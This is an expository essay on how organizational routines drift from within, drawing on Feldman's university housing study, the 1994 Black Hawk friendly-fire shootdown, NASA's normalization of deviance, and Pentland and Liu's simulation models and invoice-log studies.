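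An incomplete pattern doesn't guarantee that performances will vary. People could fill the same gap the same way every time, out of habit. They need a reason to fill it differently, such as a change in circumstances or in who does the work. The housing department had plenty of both. Exam timetables differed, roommates quarrelled, and for years a dozen halls had hired staff and received students in their own ways. The department was in effect trying out a dozen versions at once, and the administrator who centralized the screening drew on many of the ideas that directors had developed in their own halls. Centralization left fewer versions to learn from, so a change that people keep may reduce later variation.

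The claim that a routine can change "without an outside cause" has to mean that no new event or order is needed to force the change, because the ordinary differences between one occasion and the next provide enough variation. The outside world still influences performances, since it partly determines the circumstances in which they take place.

### Which variations people keep

Staff could perform a routine differently for years without changing its underlying pattern, which Pentland and Rueter describe as a grammar. Feldman claims that the grammar itself can change. She compares this to how an English speaker might express approval. The speaker can choose between "good" and "nice work", borrow "bon" from French, or make up a new English usage, such as "rad" when it was new. She notes that words enter the dictionary only after people have used them for some time, and that a change in the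 official rules may likewise record a change that has already taken place.

The least developed part of the argument is its account of why some variations survive. The housing study contains at least three answers. Building directors copied the damage inventory from a colleague because it suited their idea of the job. An administrator with the authority to do so imposed the new hiring process, with general agreement at first. The traffic plan survived because it pleased practically everyone, including the parents. In each case people judged an outcome against some idea of what the routine was for, but this doesn't tell an observer in advance which variation they will keep. If the directors had rejected the inventory because it took too much time, their wish to be efficient would have explained that just as easily. Feldman's explanation has more support than this suggests, since the directors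 told her what bothered them about the old routine. Still, it is a reconstruction of what happened and would be difficult to turn into a prediction.

People may also keep a variation for reasons that have little to do with ideals, such as convenience and the lack of any objection. Suppose a staff member finds it quicker to go through the inventory with only one roommate, and nobody objects, so she does it again in the next room. The following year she shows a new colleague how the inspection works, and he learns that one roommate is enough. In most of Feldman's cases, people instead noticed an outcome and responded to it, but the four premises cover both kinds of case.

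### Whose version prevails

A new pattern guides the next performance only if the people performing the routine at least go along with it. In hiring, the central administrators had the authority to write the rules, but Feldman reports that the building directors followed them sometimes happily, sometimes reluctantly and sometimes not at all. The administrators could therefore change the official process but not fully control how the halls chose their staff. By the end of the study, neither side had clearly won. Feldman expected the disagreement to produce further changes, which seems reasonable, though a standoff can also last for years without moving the routine in any particular direction.

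Dionysiou and Tsoukas (2013), in *Understanding the (Re)creation of Routines from Within*, draw on the work of the philosopher George Herbert Mead to explain how people with different versions of a routine manage to perform it together. Mead used the term "role taking" for the ability to see one's own conduct from another person's position and adjust it accordingly. Dionysiou and Tsoukas argue that when participants do this, their separate actions begin to fit into a joint performance while their understandings of the routine come to overlap, and each process supports the other.

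The damage inspection can illustrate how this might work. A student who has never gone through an inventory doesn't know whether the staff member has come to help, to accuse or to fill in a form. The staff member expects the student to be defensive and starts with damage that was already on the list in September. The student takes this as a sign that the inspection is meant to be fair and points out a scratch the staff member missed. By the tenth room, the staff member has a settled way of doing inspections and some idea of herself as the person who does them. Dionysiou and Tsoukas likewise argue that participants develop distinct selves in the context of a routine. A building director and a resident need not have the same idea of the inspection, so long as each can anticipate what the other will do. Dionysiou and Tsoukas can therefore treat the ostensive aspect as one structure and still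 allow for several versions of it.

Their paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure how far understandings converge in practice. The model seems most plausible where people deal with each other directly and often. It is less useful for explaining the quarrel over hiring, because people can anticipate what others want without agreeing with them. The building directors probably understood quite well why the administrators liked a uniform staff. That understanding may even have helped them get around the official process.

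Role taking could spread a variation or suppress it. A staff member who thinks of inspecting a room with one roommate might do it because she expects the student to be grateful, or drop the idea because she expects the building director to object. Dionysiou and Tsoukas describe how routines are created and recreated, and recreating a routine can leave it mostly unchanged.

### Memory and reflection

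The third premise also requires something to carry a variation into the next performance, such as a participant's memory or a saved form that someone reuses. Otherwise, performances could vary indefinitely without changing the pattern.

It is less clear whether participants must also reflect on the routine. Feldman puts great weight on reflection. In her description, people do things, think about what they are doing, and do different things as a result. She concludes that the potential for change is intrinsic to routines "so long as human agents perform them". In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman and colleagues trace a similar view to the American philosopher John Dewey, who distinguished intelligent habit from dead or mindless habit. They hold that organizational routines are rarely dead in this sense.

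The four premises are weaker than this, since they require only that people keep some variations. Nelson and Winter's swimming pupil kept a better technique without being able to describe it, and groups may be able to do something similar. In *On the Emergence of Routines*, Schmidt and Deppermann (2023) followed successive performances of the same task in theatre rehearsals and found that a shared history of working together lets people coordinate smoothly, often without making anything explicit. This is good evidence that a group's past can guide its next performance without much discussion, but weaker evidence that reflection is unnecessary, because the purpose of a rehearsal is to work on the performance.

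The carpet sellers may be a better example, although Feldman introduces them only as an obstruction. They had started selling in the lobbies gradually, over years, and she mentions no decision by the department to make them part of the weekend. Each seller presumably thought about where carpets would sell, and trading in the lobbies could become a regular part of the move-in routine without anyone thinking about the routine as a whole. If that is roughly what happened, a routine can change because many people think about their own small part in it, and perhaps also through habits that nobody thinks about.

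Reflection probably matters more for the direction of change. A department that compares each weekend with its ideals may move towards them, or at least notice when it moves away. Variations that people keep for convenience could change a routine in any direction, including one that every participant would reject if asked.

### Why change does not have to follow

By this argument, a routine can change from within, but not every routine has to, and Feldman and Pentland did not claim otherwise. In their account, the same relation between pattern and performance can produce anything from apparent stability to considerable change. If participants correct or forget every departure, the pattern stays as it was and may even become more familiar. The changes they keep may also cancel out, as when a hall relaxes a rule one year and tightens it the next. For change to accumulate, later variations have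 to build on earlier ones, as the separate site for traders built on the new traffic plan.

Howard-Grenville (2005), in *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines*, studied a routine that was flexible but did not change lastingly. She took part in the work of a high-tech manufacturing company and watched people adapt the routine to the situation. Their intentions and orientations differed, so their performances did too, but the routine persisted. She attributes this to the organizational context as well as to the participants. Her case satisfies the first two premises about as well as the housing department case does, so a researcher cannot conclude that a routine's pattern is changing just because people improvise within it.

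Feldman describes the change she found as a potential that happened to be realized in the routines she observed, and she lists conditions that probably helped. The participants were mostly professionals with discretion over their work. Their superiors supported attempts at change, and the department's units were loosely connected, so a change in one did not immediately meet resistance from another. Administrators planned some of the largest changes she recorded, so it is unclear whether the changes count as drift. She left the budgeting routine out of the article because describing how it "did and did not change" would have taken too much space. The three cases above are therefore good evidence that participants' reactions can change a routine, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens.

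Feldman was unsure how routines performed more than once a year would change. Frequent repetition gives people more chances to try something different, which might speed up change. But people who have to start the next round immediately may have no time to think about the last one, while the housing staff she studied had most of a year to do so.

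## Drift distinguished from variation, redesign and outside causes

The housing department's routines changed a great deal in four years, but administrators planned much of that change. Deciding whether a routine has drifted requires a narrower test than whether it is different now. As a working definition, a routine undergoes endogenous drift when three conditions hold:

1. The pattern changes, as well as the performances.
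2. The change accumulates over performances, with later departures building on earlier ones.
3. Neither an outside event nor a single decision accounts for it.

The word "single" matters because people make decisions whenever they perform a routine, so a definition that excluded all decisions would exclude almost every case. A routine can drift through many deliberate choices if nobody chose the overall result.

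### What the conditions exclude

Suppose room inspections take ten to twenty minutes, depending on the room and the student. If the spread is the same five years later and the staff still go about inspections in the same way, the routine has varied without drifting. Random differences can produce drift if each performance starts from the previous one. For example, a staff member's omissions can add up if she copies last year's completed form, which already lacks an item, but not if she works from the original checklist and skips a different item each time.

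Results can also change while the pattern stays the same. Feldman cites Robert Burgelman's study of Intel, where the product mix changed because middle managers kept following internal rules, without a decision by top management. An observer who looked only at Intel's products might conclude that its rules had changed.

Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can Small Variations Accumulate into Big Changes?* that changing a pattern through small variations requires forgetting as well as accumulation. Without forgetting, the variations merely "pile up (like dirty laundry)". For example, a department that has learned five ways to inspect a room but can still use the original one has a larger repertoire, but its routine would have changed more deeply if nobody remembered the original way.

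An administrator who issues a new checklist redesigns the routine, and her decision explains the change even if the staff take years to adopt it. Slow change is therefore poor evidence of drift. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page from an online course on risk engineering, contrasts drift with a strategy in which somebody chooses an end state, expects resistance, and divides the change into steps small enough for opponents to miss. The two could look identical to an outsider for years, and telling them apart would require the minutes of a private meeting or a candid account from a participant.

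Learning towards a known target can also be gradual and cumulative, but its endpoint is predictable. For example, new staff may get a little better at inspections each week until they match their experienced colleagues. Feldman's cases of striving are harder to classify because each success changed what people were aiming for. If earlier performances change the target, and nobody planned the series of targets, the result may count as drift even though somebody wanted each improvement.

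Adaptation is a change in a routine caused by a change in its surroundings. If the university moves its exams forward a week and inspections move with them, the new timetable explains the change, and inspections would probably move back if the exams did.

Among the main housing cases, the damage inventory comes closest to meeting these conditions for drift, because the directors copied it from a colleague, apparently without being told to. But the change built up mainly as more halls adopted the inventory, so it may be better described as an invention that spread. The move-in reform began as a central redesign, and an outside event, a football game, later disrupted it.

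### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Safety researchers have studied gradual departures from rules mostly by working backwards from accidents. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and command post, was controlling both flights. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for the US Congress, noted that the Air Force's investigation had focused on command and control problems. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook explained the accident partly by "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

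In Snook's account, the daily practice of several units drifted from the written procedure. Bisbey (2014) sets out Snook's explanation in four stages in an undergraduate thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*. Designers write rules for the worst case, in which units depend closely on one another. On ordinary days, staff find many of these rules unnecessary. Each unit then adapts them to its own work, and every day without an incident makes the adapted version seem more normal. Eventually a rare situation makes the units depend on one another again. Each unit assumes that the others are following the written rules, although it often does not follow them itself.

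The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters shows how this might happen. One controller looked after aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone and was meant to hand them over at the boundary to a second controller, who looked after aircraft inside it. Crews normally skipped this step for helicopters. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, suggest that two handovers seemed wasteful for helicopters that usually stayed only briefly, near the edge of the zone. On the day of the shootdown, the Black Hawks flew much deeper, towards the town of Irbil. They gave their destination as a call sign that the first controller did not recognize or look up, and he thought they were still near the boundary. The second controller did not know they were in the zone at all.

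On ordinary days the shortcut saved work and did no visible harm, which helps explain why nobody corrected it. The commander of the whole operation regularly flew on the helicopters as a passenger, and even he got the mistaken impression that the AWACS crews were monitoring them effectively.

The evidence that this practice drifted is weaker than the story makes it seem. Leveson and colleagues write that it had "probably evolved over time", but they inferred this from how the crews worked in 1994. They also found that nobody had established procedures for AWACS crews handling helicopters in the zone, so the crews adapted what they did with aeroplanes. The crews can hardly have drifted from a written procedure, then, though they may well have drifted from an earlier practice.

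Some other causes of the shootdown were decisions. The Black Hawks had an official exception to the rule that fighters must check the zone for hostile aircraft before others enter, so they went in before the check. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception. After the mission changed in 1991, the organization abolished a post that coordinated the Army's helicopters with the Air Force, without setting up another way to coordinate them.

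Leveson and colleagues also dispute Snook's claim that the handover was missed because a computer terminal failure interfered with communication between the two controllers. They reply that crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat next to each other. If they are right, the case for drift is somewhat stronger, because the omission was the crews' usual practice rather than an accident of that day.

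### Normalization of deviance at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. The shuttle's designers had intended the joints sealed by the O-rings never to fail, yet O-rings had been damaged on fourteen of the twenty-four earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, their repeated fixes seemed to work. The publisher's description of Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) calls the process an "incremental descent into poor judgment" and the launch a mistake rather than misconduct.

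Here, the damage that engineers and managers considered acceptable drifted from the performance they had originally expected of the seals. The standard they worked to also changed. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan refers to incidents outside "what had become defined as the acceptable parameters". By then, engineers were comparing new damage with limits that earlier damage had helped to set, much as the staff member compares a room with last year's incomplete form.

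Everyone at the agency knew about the damage, so secrecy in the usual sense cannot explain why the process continued. Vaughan argues that people failed to see how their own definition of the risk was changing. The flight after a damaged one might have less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they understood the problem. An unprecedented incident seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look normal.

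NASA's formal review before each launch had four tiers and was meant to be adversarial, but senior administrators depended on the project engineers for information. A finding that the seals were safe to fly therefore became the basis for later assessments. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure obscured how serious the problem was.

The AWACS crews left out a step, whereas people at NASA were reassured partly because, as Astronomy magazine puts it, "every prescribed procedure was followed and every box checked." An inspector who compared the crews' conduct with the expected handover could have found the discrepancy, but might have found little wrong with NASA's review process while the judgments made in it became steadily more permissive. Managers did waive the requirement for undamaged seals, but no single waiver explains how much the judgments changed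 from first to last. The O-ring decisions therefore fit the first two conditions for endogenous drift well, and the third unless outside pressure explains the change.

### Why the written rule is a poor baseline

Researchers in routine dynamics treat the written rule as an artifact and measure change in a routine's pattern against its earlier pattern. On this view, the AWACS crews' actual routine for helicopters had no handover. It drifted only if the crews had once handed helicopters over, or had at least treated that as normal, and gradually stopped. If they had never done so, the gap between rule and practice existed from the start, and their failure to close it was not drift.

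A gap between rule and practice can also open while the routine stays the same. Dekker (2003), a safety researcher, quotes Snook's description of the response to the shootdown, which included rules in documents "several inches thick" intended to guarantee that nothing similar happened again. When a rulebook like that arrives, the gap grows even though nobody has changed what they do. If a manager instead rewrites the manual to match an existing shortcut, the gap closes, but the routine has still drifted.

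Vaughan's account is closer to routine dynamics than Snook's, because it follows what people in the organization came to regard as normal. Both concepts come from disasters, but drift in a routine need not lead to one. Bisbey observes that researchers had gathered all their information on practical drift after accidents. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Dekker's objection that people may depart from procedure as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Investigators look for departures after a crash but seldom after an uneventful flight. The same page quotes another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, who thinks variable performance normally leads to "a drift to success", as people learn to handle uncertainty.

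The earlier pattern is harder to use as a baseline than a manual that can be dated and reread, because the way a crew worked three years ago may survive only in a few people's memories. The written rule also still matters when others rely on it. The fighter pilots had been told repeatedly that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, and it made little difference to them whether the AWACS crews' practice was new or old.

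### Hidden outside causes

A sceptic could find an outside cause for any of these changes. The building director designed her inventory because parents paid for damage too readily. In the AWACS case, defence budgets were shrinking while the number of operations grew, and crews were working faster with inadequate training. NASA had to meet its launch schedule partly to secure its annual funding from Congress.

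Jens Rasmussen, an early theorist of safety in complex systems, explained "drift to danger" mainly by such pressures. He argued that competition pushes managers to save money and workers try to reduce effort, so work gradually moves towards the limits of safe performance. If this is generally true, changes called "endogenous" may only be those whose outside causes nobody has investigated.

Outside circumstances contribute to practically every change in a routine. A defender of endogenous change can concede this and ask whether the outside trigger or the routine's own history explains the direction of the change. For example, the football fixture that upset the move-in weekend explains why Housing had to change the dates, and almost any housing department would probably have done something similar. But after her fieldwork ended, Feldman learned that the director of athletics was now serving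 ice cream to arriving students, which the fixture does not so easily explain. She thinks Housing was reusing the approach it had taken with the city police. A department without that experience might simply have complained about the fixture.

NASA is a harder case. The whole shuttle program was under pressure to launch on time, yet the agency always stopped flights to repair problems it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Schedule pressure alone therefore doesn't explain why it tolerated damaged O-rings. The record of safe returns helps explain that, but the O-ring problem was also more ambiguous than a cracked duct from the start.

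The loss of Columbia gives the sceptic a better argument. Seventeen years after Challenger, and after many reforms, NASA had again come to accept damage that its designers had not intended, this time from foam striking the shuttle. Decisions about two different technical faults had moved in the same direction. Vaughan attributes both accidents to the whole organizational system, including the budgets and political demands imposed on it. In her view, the decisions about each fault and the environment in which people made them jointly produced the accidents, so neither is a clean example of endogenous change.

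These cases also show a weakness in the working definition, which excludes outside events but may miss a steady outside pressure. If a constant shortage of money would push any crew towards the same shortcut, whatever its past, the shortage explains the direction of change and should count as an outside cause. Where pressure and history both contribute, it may make more sense to say how much of the change is endogenous than to classify all of it one way.

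An observer could tell the two explanations apart by following several groups that start with the same pattern, work under the same conditions and do not copy one another. If outside pressure determines the direction of change, the groups should change in similar ways. If each routine's history matters more, small early differences should grow until the groups have different patterns.

Divergence between groups would be more informative, provided the observer had ruled out differences in local conditions. Similar changes would be ambiguous, because people in every group may prefer the easier way of doing something even without outside pressure. Removing the pressure would help somewhat. If AWACS crews with more time and staff started handing helicopters over again, the workload was probably sustaining the shortcut. If they did not, the routine's history might be sustaining it, but the workload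 could still have caused it originally.

Organizations rarely provide such groups. The university's dozen halls came fairly close, but their directors copied one another, and Feldman did not see how their differences began. A computer simulation can exclude outside events altogether. Pentland and colleagues used one to study how a routine changes through its own history alone. In their model, minor variations could alter a routine irreversibly over a wide range of conditions, making some previously possible patterns of action impossible.

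## Models of a routine that copies its own past

To simulate a routine, researchers first have to express it in numbers. They usually start with a version of Pentland and Feldman's narrative network. Michigan State University's *Networks of Action* describes a version whose nodes are the steps of a routine, linked in the order they can occur.

Liu (2013), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Digitized Organizational Routines*, uses the example of hiring university teachers. A department identifies candidates, screens them and submits a list to the provost, a senior university officer. Nine times out of ten, the provost approves the list and the department interviews the candidates. If the provost doesn't approve the list, the department has to identify more candidates.

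A transition matrix for this routine has one row and one column for each action. Each number is the probability that the action in the column comes next, given that the action in the row has just happened.

| | 1 Identify | 2 Screen | 3 Submit | 4 Approve | 5 Reject | 6 Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Identify | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 Screen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 Submit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
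| 4 Approve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 Reject | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Interview | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To generate a performance, a computer starts in the first row, picks the next action according to that row's probabilities, moves to that action's row, and repeats this until it reaches a row of zeros. In this example, 90% of performances go straight to interviews in five steps, 9% include one rejection and take nine steps, and the remaining 1% include two or more rejections. The matrix also allows performances that no department has carried out, such as one with twenty consecutive rejections.

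A routine branches where it can go forward in more than one way, and loops where it returns to an earlier action. The hiring example has two branches, approval and rejection, and one loop. Liu measures a routine's complexity by its branches and loops, and treats their number as equal to the number of non-zero entries in the matrix. The two counts differ in the hiring example, where three of the six non-zero entries represent steps that always follow the previous one. The simulations use the count of entries.

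A matrix like this is a first-order Markov model, in which the next action depends only on the current one. The provost is as likely to approve a list after five rejections as on the first attempt, which seems unrealistic. Liu defends the model as the simplest that can produce varied performances from one pattern, and cites an analysis of a small number of real routines that supported it.

### A matrix that its own performances rewrite

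In the hiring matrix, performances vary but the routine itself never changes, because no performance alters the probabilities. *Dynamics of Organizational Routines* (Pentland, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) removes this restriction by treating the matrix as a summary of past performances, so each new performance can alter the probabilities for later ones. Liu, a co-author of the paper, extends the model in the dissertation.

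In Liu's version, the modeller first fixes a set of possible actions, usually ten, and starts with a matrix whose links are random. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It generates a performance from the matrix, and stops any that runs to five times the number of available actions, since a loop could otherwise go on forever.
2. It gives each action in the performance a small chance of changing. It may delete the action, replace it, or insert another one drawn at random from the set, so 1, 2, 3, 4 might become 1, 2, 4 or 1, 2, 8, 4.
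3. It applies a selection rule and discards the performance if it fails. In the simplest version there is no rule, and every performance passes.
4. It adds the performance to a memory that holds a fixed number of recent ones, and drops the oldest. The average of the performances in memory becomes the new matrix.

The matrix corresponds to the ostensive aspect, understood as a history rather than an idea in anyone's head. The second step introduces variation, and the fourth retains it. In Liu's basic experiment, the chance of variation ranged up to about 5% per action. At that rate, a performance of ten actions would be unaltered only about 60% of the time. The memory held between one and fifty performances.

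### What variation and memory did

Liu ran the model from 1,000 random starting networks, for 50 rounds and for 500. To measure change, Liu counted the matrix entries that had gone from zero to non-zero or the reverse. Liu also recorded whether the routine had become more or less complex, and combined the two measures into an "evolutionary trajectory".

Without variation, a routine in this kind of model eventually settles into a fixed pattern, because the memory holds only a limited number of performances. A path that no recent performance took drops out of the matrix, and only variation can bring it back. A group could therefore lose some of its ways of working even if it always copied its past faithfully.

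More variation made routines more complex, while a longer memory worked against this because the program averaged each performance with more of the others, so each counted for less. But extra variation had almost no effect on a routine's trajectory over 50 rounds when the memory was short, and clearly increased complexity when it was long. Liu attributes this to routines with a short memory quickly becoming locked in, however much variation there is.

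If the memory holds one performance, the matrix records only that performance and will usually be very simple, but a single variation can replace the whole pattern in the next round. A simple routine may therefore be highly unstable, which makes "locked in" a misleading description here. Liu likewise writes elsewhere in the dissertation that a routine with enough variation and little retention can change very quickly.

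Liu found combinations of variation and memory that balanced, so that on average routines became neither simpler nor more complex. Even then, the particular actions in a routine could keep changing. A manager who counted the steps and exceptions every year might find the same numbers and not notice that people were doing quite different things.

There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. A routine's initial complexity had the strongest influence on its trajectory, with a standardized effect about three times as large as that of variation or memory. This is probably due in large part to the random starting networks. The spread of Liu's figures implies that these networks had more than forty links on average, whereas the networks Liu later based on interviews had 18. A network that already has most of the possible links can lose more links than it can gain, as Liu acknowledges.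 The variables in the basic experiment also explained only about a fifth of the differences between trajectories.

### Two explanations for stability

People often explain stable routines by path dependence, the tendency of past actions to influence later ones. Liu wanted to compare path dependence with interdependence among the actions themselves. For example, a department cannot interview candidates before it has identified them, even if everyone has forgotten how it hired people last year. Forgetting past performances might therefore make a routine that depends on precedent easier to change, but it would do little to one whose steps have to come in a certain order.

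Liu tested interdependence between actions by changing the selection rule. In one experiment, some actions could not come before others, and the program discarded any performance that broke this order. In another, the value of each action depended on which other actions accompanied it, and the program kept a performance only if it was better than the average of those in memory. The second rule uses the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. N is the number of parts, and K is the number of other parts that affect each part's value. When K is high, a change that improves one step is likely to make others worse, so small changes seldom improve the whole.

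The table gives each factor's standardized effect on the amount of change. A value of −0.1 means that when the factor was one standard deviation higher, the amount of change was a tenth of a standard deviation lower.

| Selection rule | Factor | After 50 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required order | Longer memory | −0.128 | −0.064 |
| Required order | More ordering constraints | −0.081 | −0.079 |
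| Better than average | Longer memory | −0.013 (not significant) | −0.041 |
| Better than average | More dependence between actions | −0.127 | −0.007 (not significant) |

Liu concludes from these results that interdependence can also lock a routine in, contrary to the usual view that only path dependence does. This seems true of the model. The figures don't show which factor matters more, because neither has a larger effect throughout. All the effects are fairly small, and their size depends partly on how widely Liu varied each factor. The result for required order isn't very surprising, since a rule that discards many new performances leaves fewer to change the matrix.

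### Copying a fixed source and copying the last performance

In these models, a routine copies its own past. The small calculation below shows how much this matters, using illustrative figures that do not come from any of the studies.

Suppose staff depart from the usual way of doing a job in 5% of performances. If they always work from a fixed source, such as a checklist that nobody edits, a departure on Monday doesn't affect what they do on Tuesday. About 95% of performances will follow the source, however many times they do the job.

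Now suppose each performance copies the previous one, again with a 5% chance of departing from it, and that once the original has gone nobody returns to it. The twentieth performance will conform only if all twenty copies were faithful:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance is therefore 36%, and after 100 performances it is 0.6%. The staff are as careful as before, but every departure now becomes the model for the next performance.

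The assumption that nobody returns to the original matters. Suppose that after a departure, each new performance has a 20% chance of restoring the original, perhaps because an experienced colleague notices. The proportion of performances that conform then falls to 80% and stays around there, because departures (5% of the conforming 80%) equal returns (20% of the other 20%). Even fairly unreliable correction can therefore keep a routine near its original pattern indefinitely.

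Most groups remember more than the last performance. Suppose a group remembers ten, nine of them identical and one containing a variant that is no better or worse. Each new performance copies one of the ten at random and replaces one at random. If no further variation occurs, all the remembered performances will eventually be descendants of just one of the original ten. Each original is equally likely to be that one, so the variant has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of becoming the whole group's way of doing the job, even though nobody preferred it.

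When the variant takes over, it needs 90 performances on average. In a memory of fifty, its chance of taking over would be 2%, and it would need about 2,450 performances. This fits Liu's description of retention as a brake. The chance also depends on which performance the memory drops. If it always dropped the oldest, as Liu's does, a new variant would have about an 18% chance in a memory of ten, because it would remain available to copy for the next ten performances.

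The same process occurs in genetic drift, where a gene variant spreads through a population by chance. The model shows that a pattern can change without anyone selecting the change. The housing department's history could not show this, because people there nearly always had a reason for what they kept. The model also shows that such change may be rare and slow when a group draws on many past performances.

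Liu notes that if retention is zero, history has no effect and the process is stationary. This is the fixed-source case, where performances vary around a pattern that stays the same. But the simulations covered only memories of one performance or more, so we can learn little from them about staff who go back to the same checklist each time, or about an AI agent that starts every run from the same system prompt.

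### Gradual change and sudden bursts

In *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes*, Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2020) simulated drift more directly, by gradually adding links to a network of actions and removing others. They found that these small changes could bring the network to a state of self-organized criticality. Near that state, another small change could set off a sudden burst of complexity and substantially alter the network's structure.

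The standard illustration of self-organized criticality is a sandpile. If someone drops grains onto it one at a time, the pile gets steeper until one more grain may do nothing or may start an avalanche. This state is called critical because a tiny cause can have an effect of almost any size, and self-organized because the pile reaches it without anyone adjusting the slope.

Suppose a routine's network of actions has two parts, with 32 paths through each, and nobody ever goes from the first part to the second. If someone finds a reason to do so and others copy it, that single link creates 32 × 32, or 1,024, new paths. Links that people added earlier within either part would have created far fewer. The number of links can therefore grow steadily while the number of possible performances jumps.

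Pentland and colleagues argued from this same simulation that lasting change requires forgetting. Removing links provides that forgetting, which happens automatically in the 2013 model because its memory is limited.

A burst of this kind makes its causes harder to find. Suppose a hospital's records show that a stable routine suddenly became much more complicated in March. The simulation suggests that this could happen after one more small change following many others, so an investigator who looked only at March might find nothing unusual. The investigator would also need records of the earlier, apparently harmless changes, which people are less likely to have kept.

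Pentland and colleagues also predict that the type of software matters. In their simulation, systems with adaptive programming were prone to these sudden shifts, while systems with deterministic programming were not. Roughly speaking, software is deterministic if a given step always leads to the same next step, as when a form goes to the same office every time. Adaptive software changes the options it offers according to what users chose before. It can turn past performances into new links, so it would plausibly carry small changes further.

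This also agrees with a broader account by Benbya, Nan and colleagues in *Complexity and Information Systems Research in the Emerging Digital World*, which introduces the journal issue where the simulation appeared. They list four features that make a system more complex: how diverse its parts are, and how adaptable, connected and interdependent they are. A system low in all four settles into a repetitive cycle and tends to ossify. At moderate levels it keeps changing without falling apart, a condition complexity researchers call the edge of chaos. Beyond some threshold, it may become chaotic and never settle into an observable pattern. Adaptive software raises at least the adaptability of the parts, but the account is too general to predict when a particular office would have a burst.

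Modellers can also build self-organized criticality deliberately. Do (2011) worked out a general recipe for local rules that produce it in adaptive networks. This makes the 2020 result less mysterious, because researchers already knew that simple rules for changing links can have this effect. But it also means that the result depends on whether people in organizations add and drop steps by the right kind of rules. The simulation cannot show whether they do, and Pentland and colleagues offer their predictions as propositions for others to test in the field.

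### What the modellers assumed

The most important assumption in the 2012 model and its extension is that past performances shape the next one. The programmers built this in, so the simulations are not evidence that people behave this way. They do show that the verbal argument from routine dynamics is coherent, because in the models variation and retention are enough to change a pattern without crises, rival firms or new managers. Before the simulations, a sceptic could reasonably have suspected that small random variations would always cancel out.

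Variation in Liu's model is random, and the actions come from a fixed set. The model could rearrange the steps of a room inspection, but it could not have produced the housing department's damage inventory, which added an action that staff had not done before. Liu suggests adding a larger pool from which new actions could enter, though the program would still pick them at random.

The model also doesn't represent people. Any action can in principle follow any other, regardless of who would have to perform it, and one central memory records everything. In an organization, an assistant who wants to skip a step can't give the provost's approval. For this reason, Liu expects division of labour to generally reduce variation.

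In *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012) instead simulated networks of individuals who carry out tasks in sequence. They distinguished procedural memory (how to do something), declarative memory (facts) and transactive memory (who knows or does what), and examined how each affects the formation, efficiency and adaptability of routines. This is closer to an office, where the routine may suffer if the one person who knows whom to call leaves, a loss that a single matrix has no obvious way to represent.

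Liu found that routines changed less when software carried out more of their actions, but this result follows mostly from the model's assumptions. The program did not allow software actions to vary at all, and it halved the variation of an action with one digital neighbour and quartered it for an action between two. The 2020 prediction about adaptive software suggests the opposite.

Liu tried to make the model realistic by drawing on 70 telephone interviews in which working MBA students each described a repetitive process from their job. The average process had about 12 actions, five branches and two loops, and Liu used these figures for some of the starting networks. But the interviews could not provide realistic values for variation, retention or selection, which drive the results. Liu's script included a question about how many previous situations people keep in mind while working, which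 sounds like retention, but the dissertation does not use the answers to estimate it.

Rounds of the simulation are also hard to translate into time. Five hundred performances of the student move-in would take 500 years, while people who perform a routine hundreds of times a day might reach 500 "by lunchtime", as Liu puts it. Most of the conditions that the model holds constant would change over 500 years, but perhaps none would change in a morning. The models are therefore probably most informative about frequent routines, which also leave the most records. Liu thinks researchers could measure variation fairly easily from detailed records of work over time, but would still find retention and selection difficult to measure.

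## What observed routines show about change and stability

Many offices now use software that passes an invoice or a patient's file from one person to the next and logs the time of each step. Researchers have searched these logs for changes in routines that nobody ordered. Others have studied cases in which people keep a routine despite having good reason to change it.

### Invoices in four organizations

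Pentland, Hærem and Hillison (2011), in *The (N)Ever-Changing World*, examined five months of invoice processing in four organizations to decide between two theories. The first predicts that a routine produces a few action sequences that stay stable, and that unusual sequences occur mainly when unusual invoices arrive. The second predicts the opposite. Invoice processing seems likely to fit the first theory, because accounting rules govern the work and auditors check it.

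The results supported the second. The routines generated hundreds of different sequences, which changed significantly during the five months "without any apparent external intervention". Unusual sequences were associated with the experience of the people doing the work, but not with large invoices or unusual vendors. The changes also did not look like improved performance or learning, which makes the finding more interesting, because people naturally change how they do a job as they get better at it.

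The researchers tested whether the process was stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities stayed the same however much individual performances varied. Hillison's (2009) dissertation on an invoice workflow system, *Digitally-Enabled Organizational Routines at the Organization-Environment Boundary*, also examined stationarity, using chi-square tests. Such a test gives the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed.

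Suppose clerks approve 900 of 1,000 invoices in the first month and query the rest, but approve 850 of 1,000 in the fifth. If the underlying probabilities had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. With only 100 invoices in each month, a difference of at least five percentage points would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

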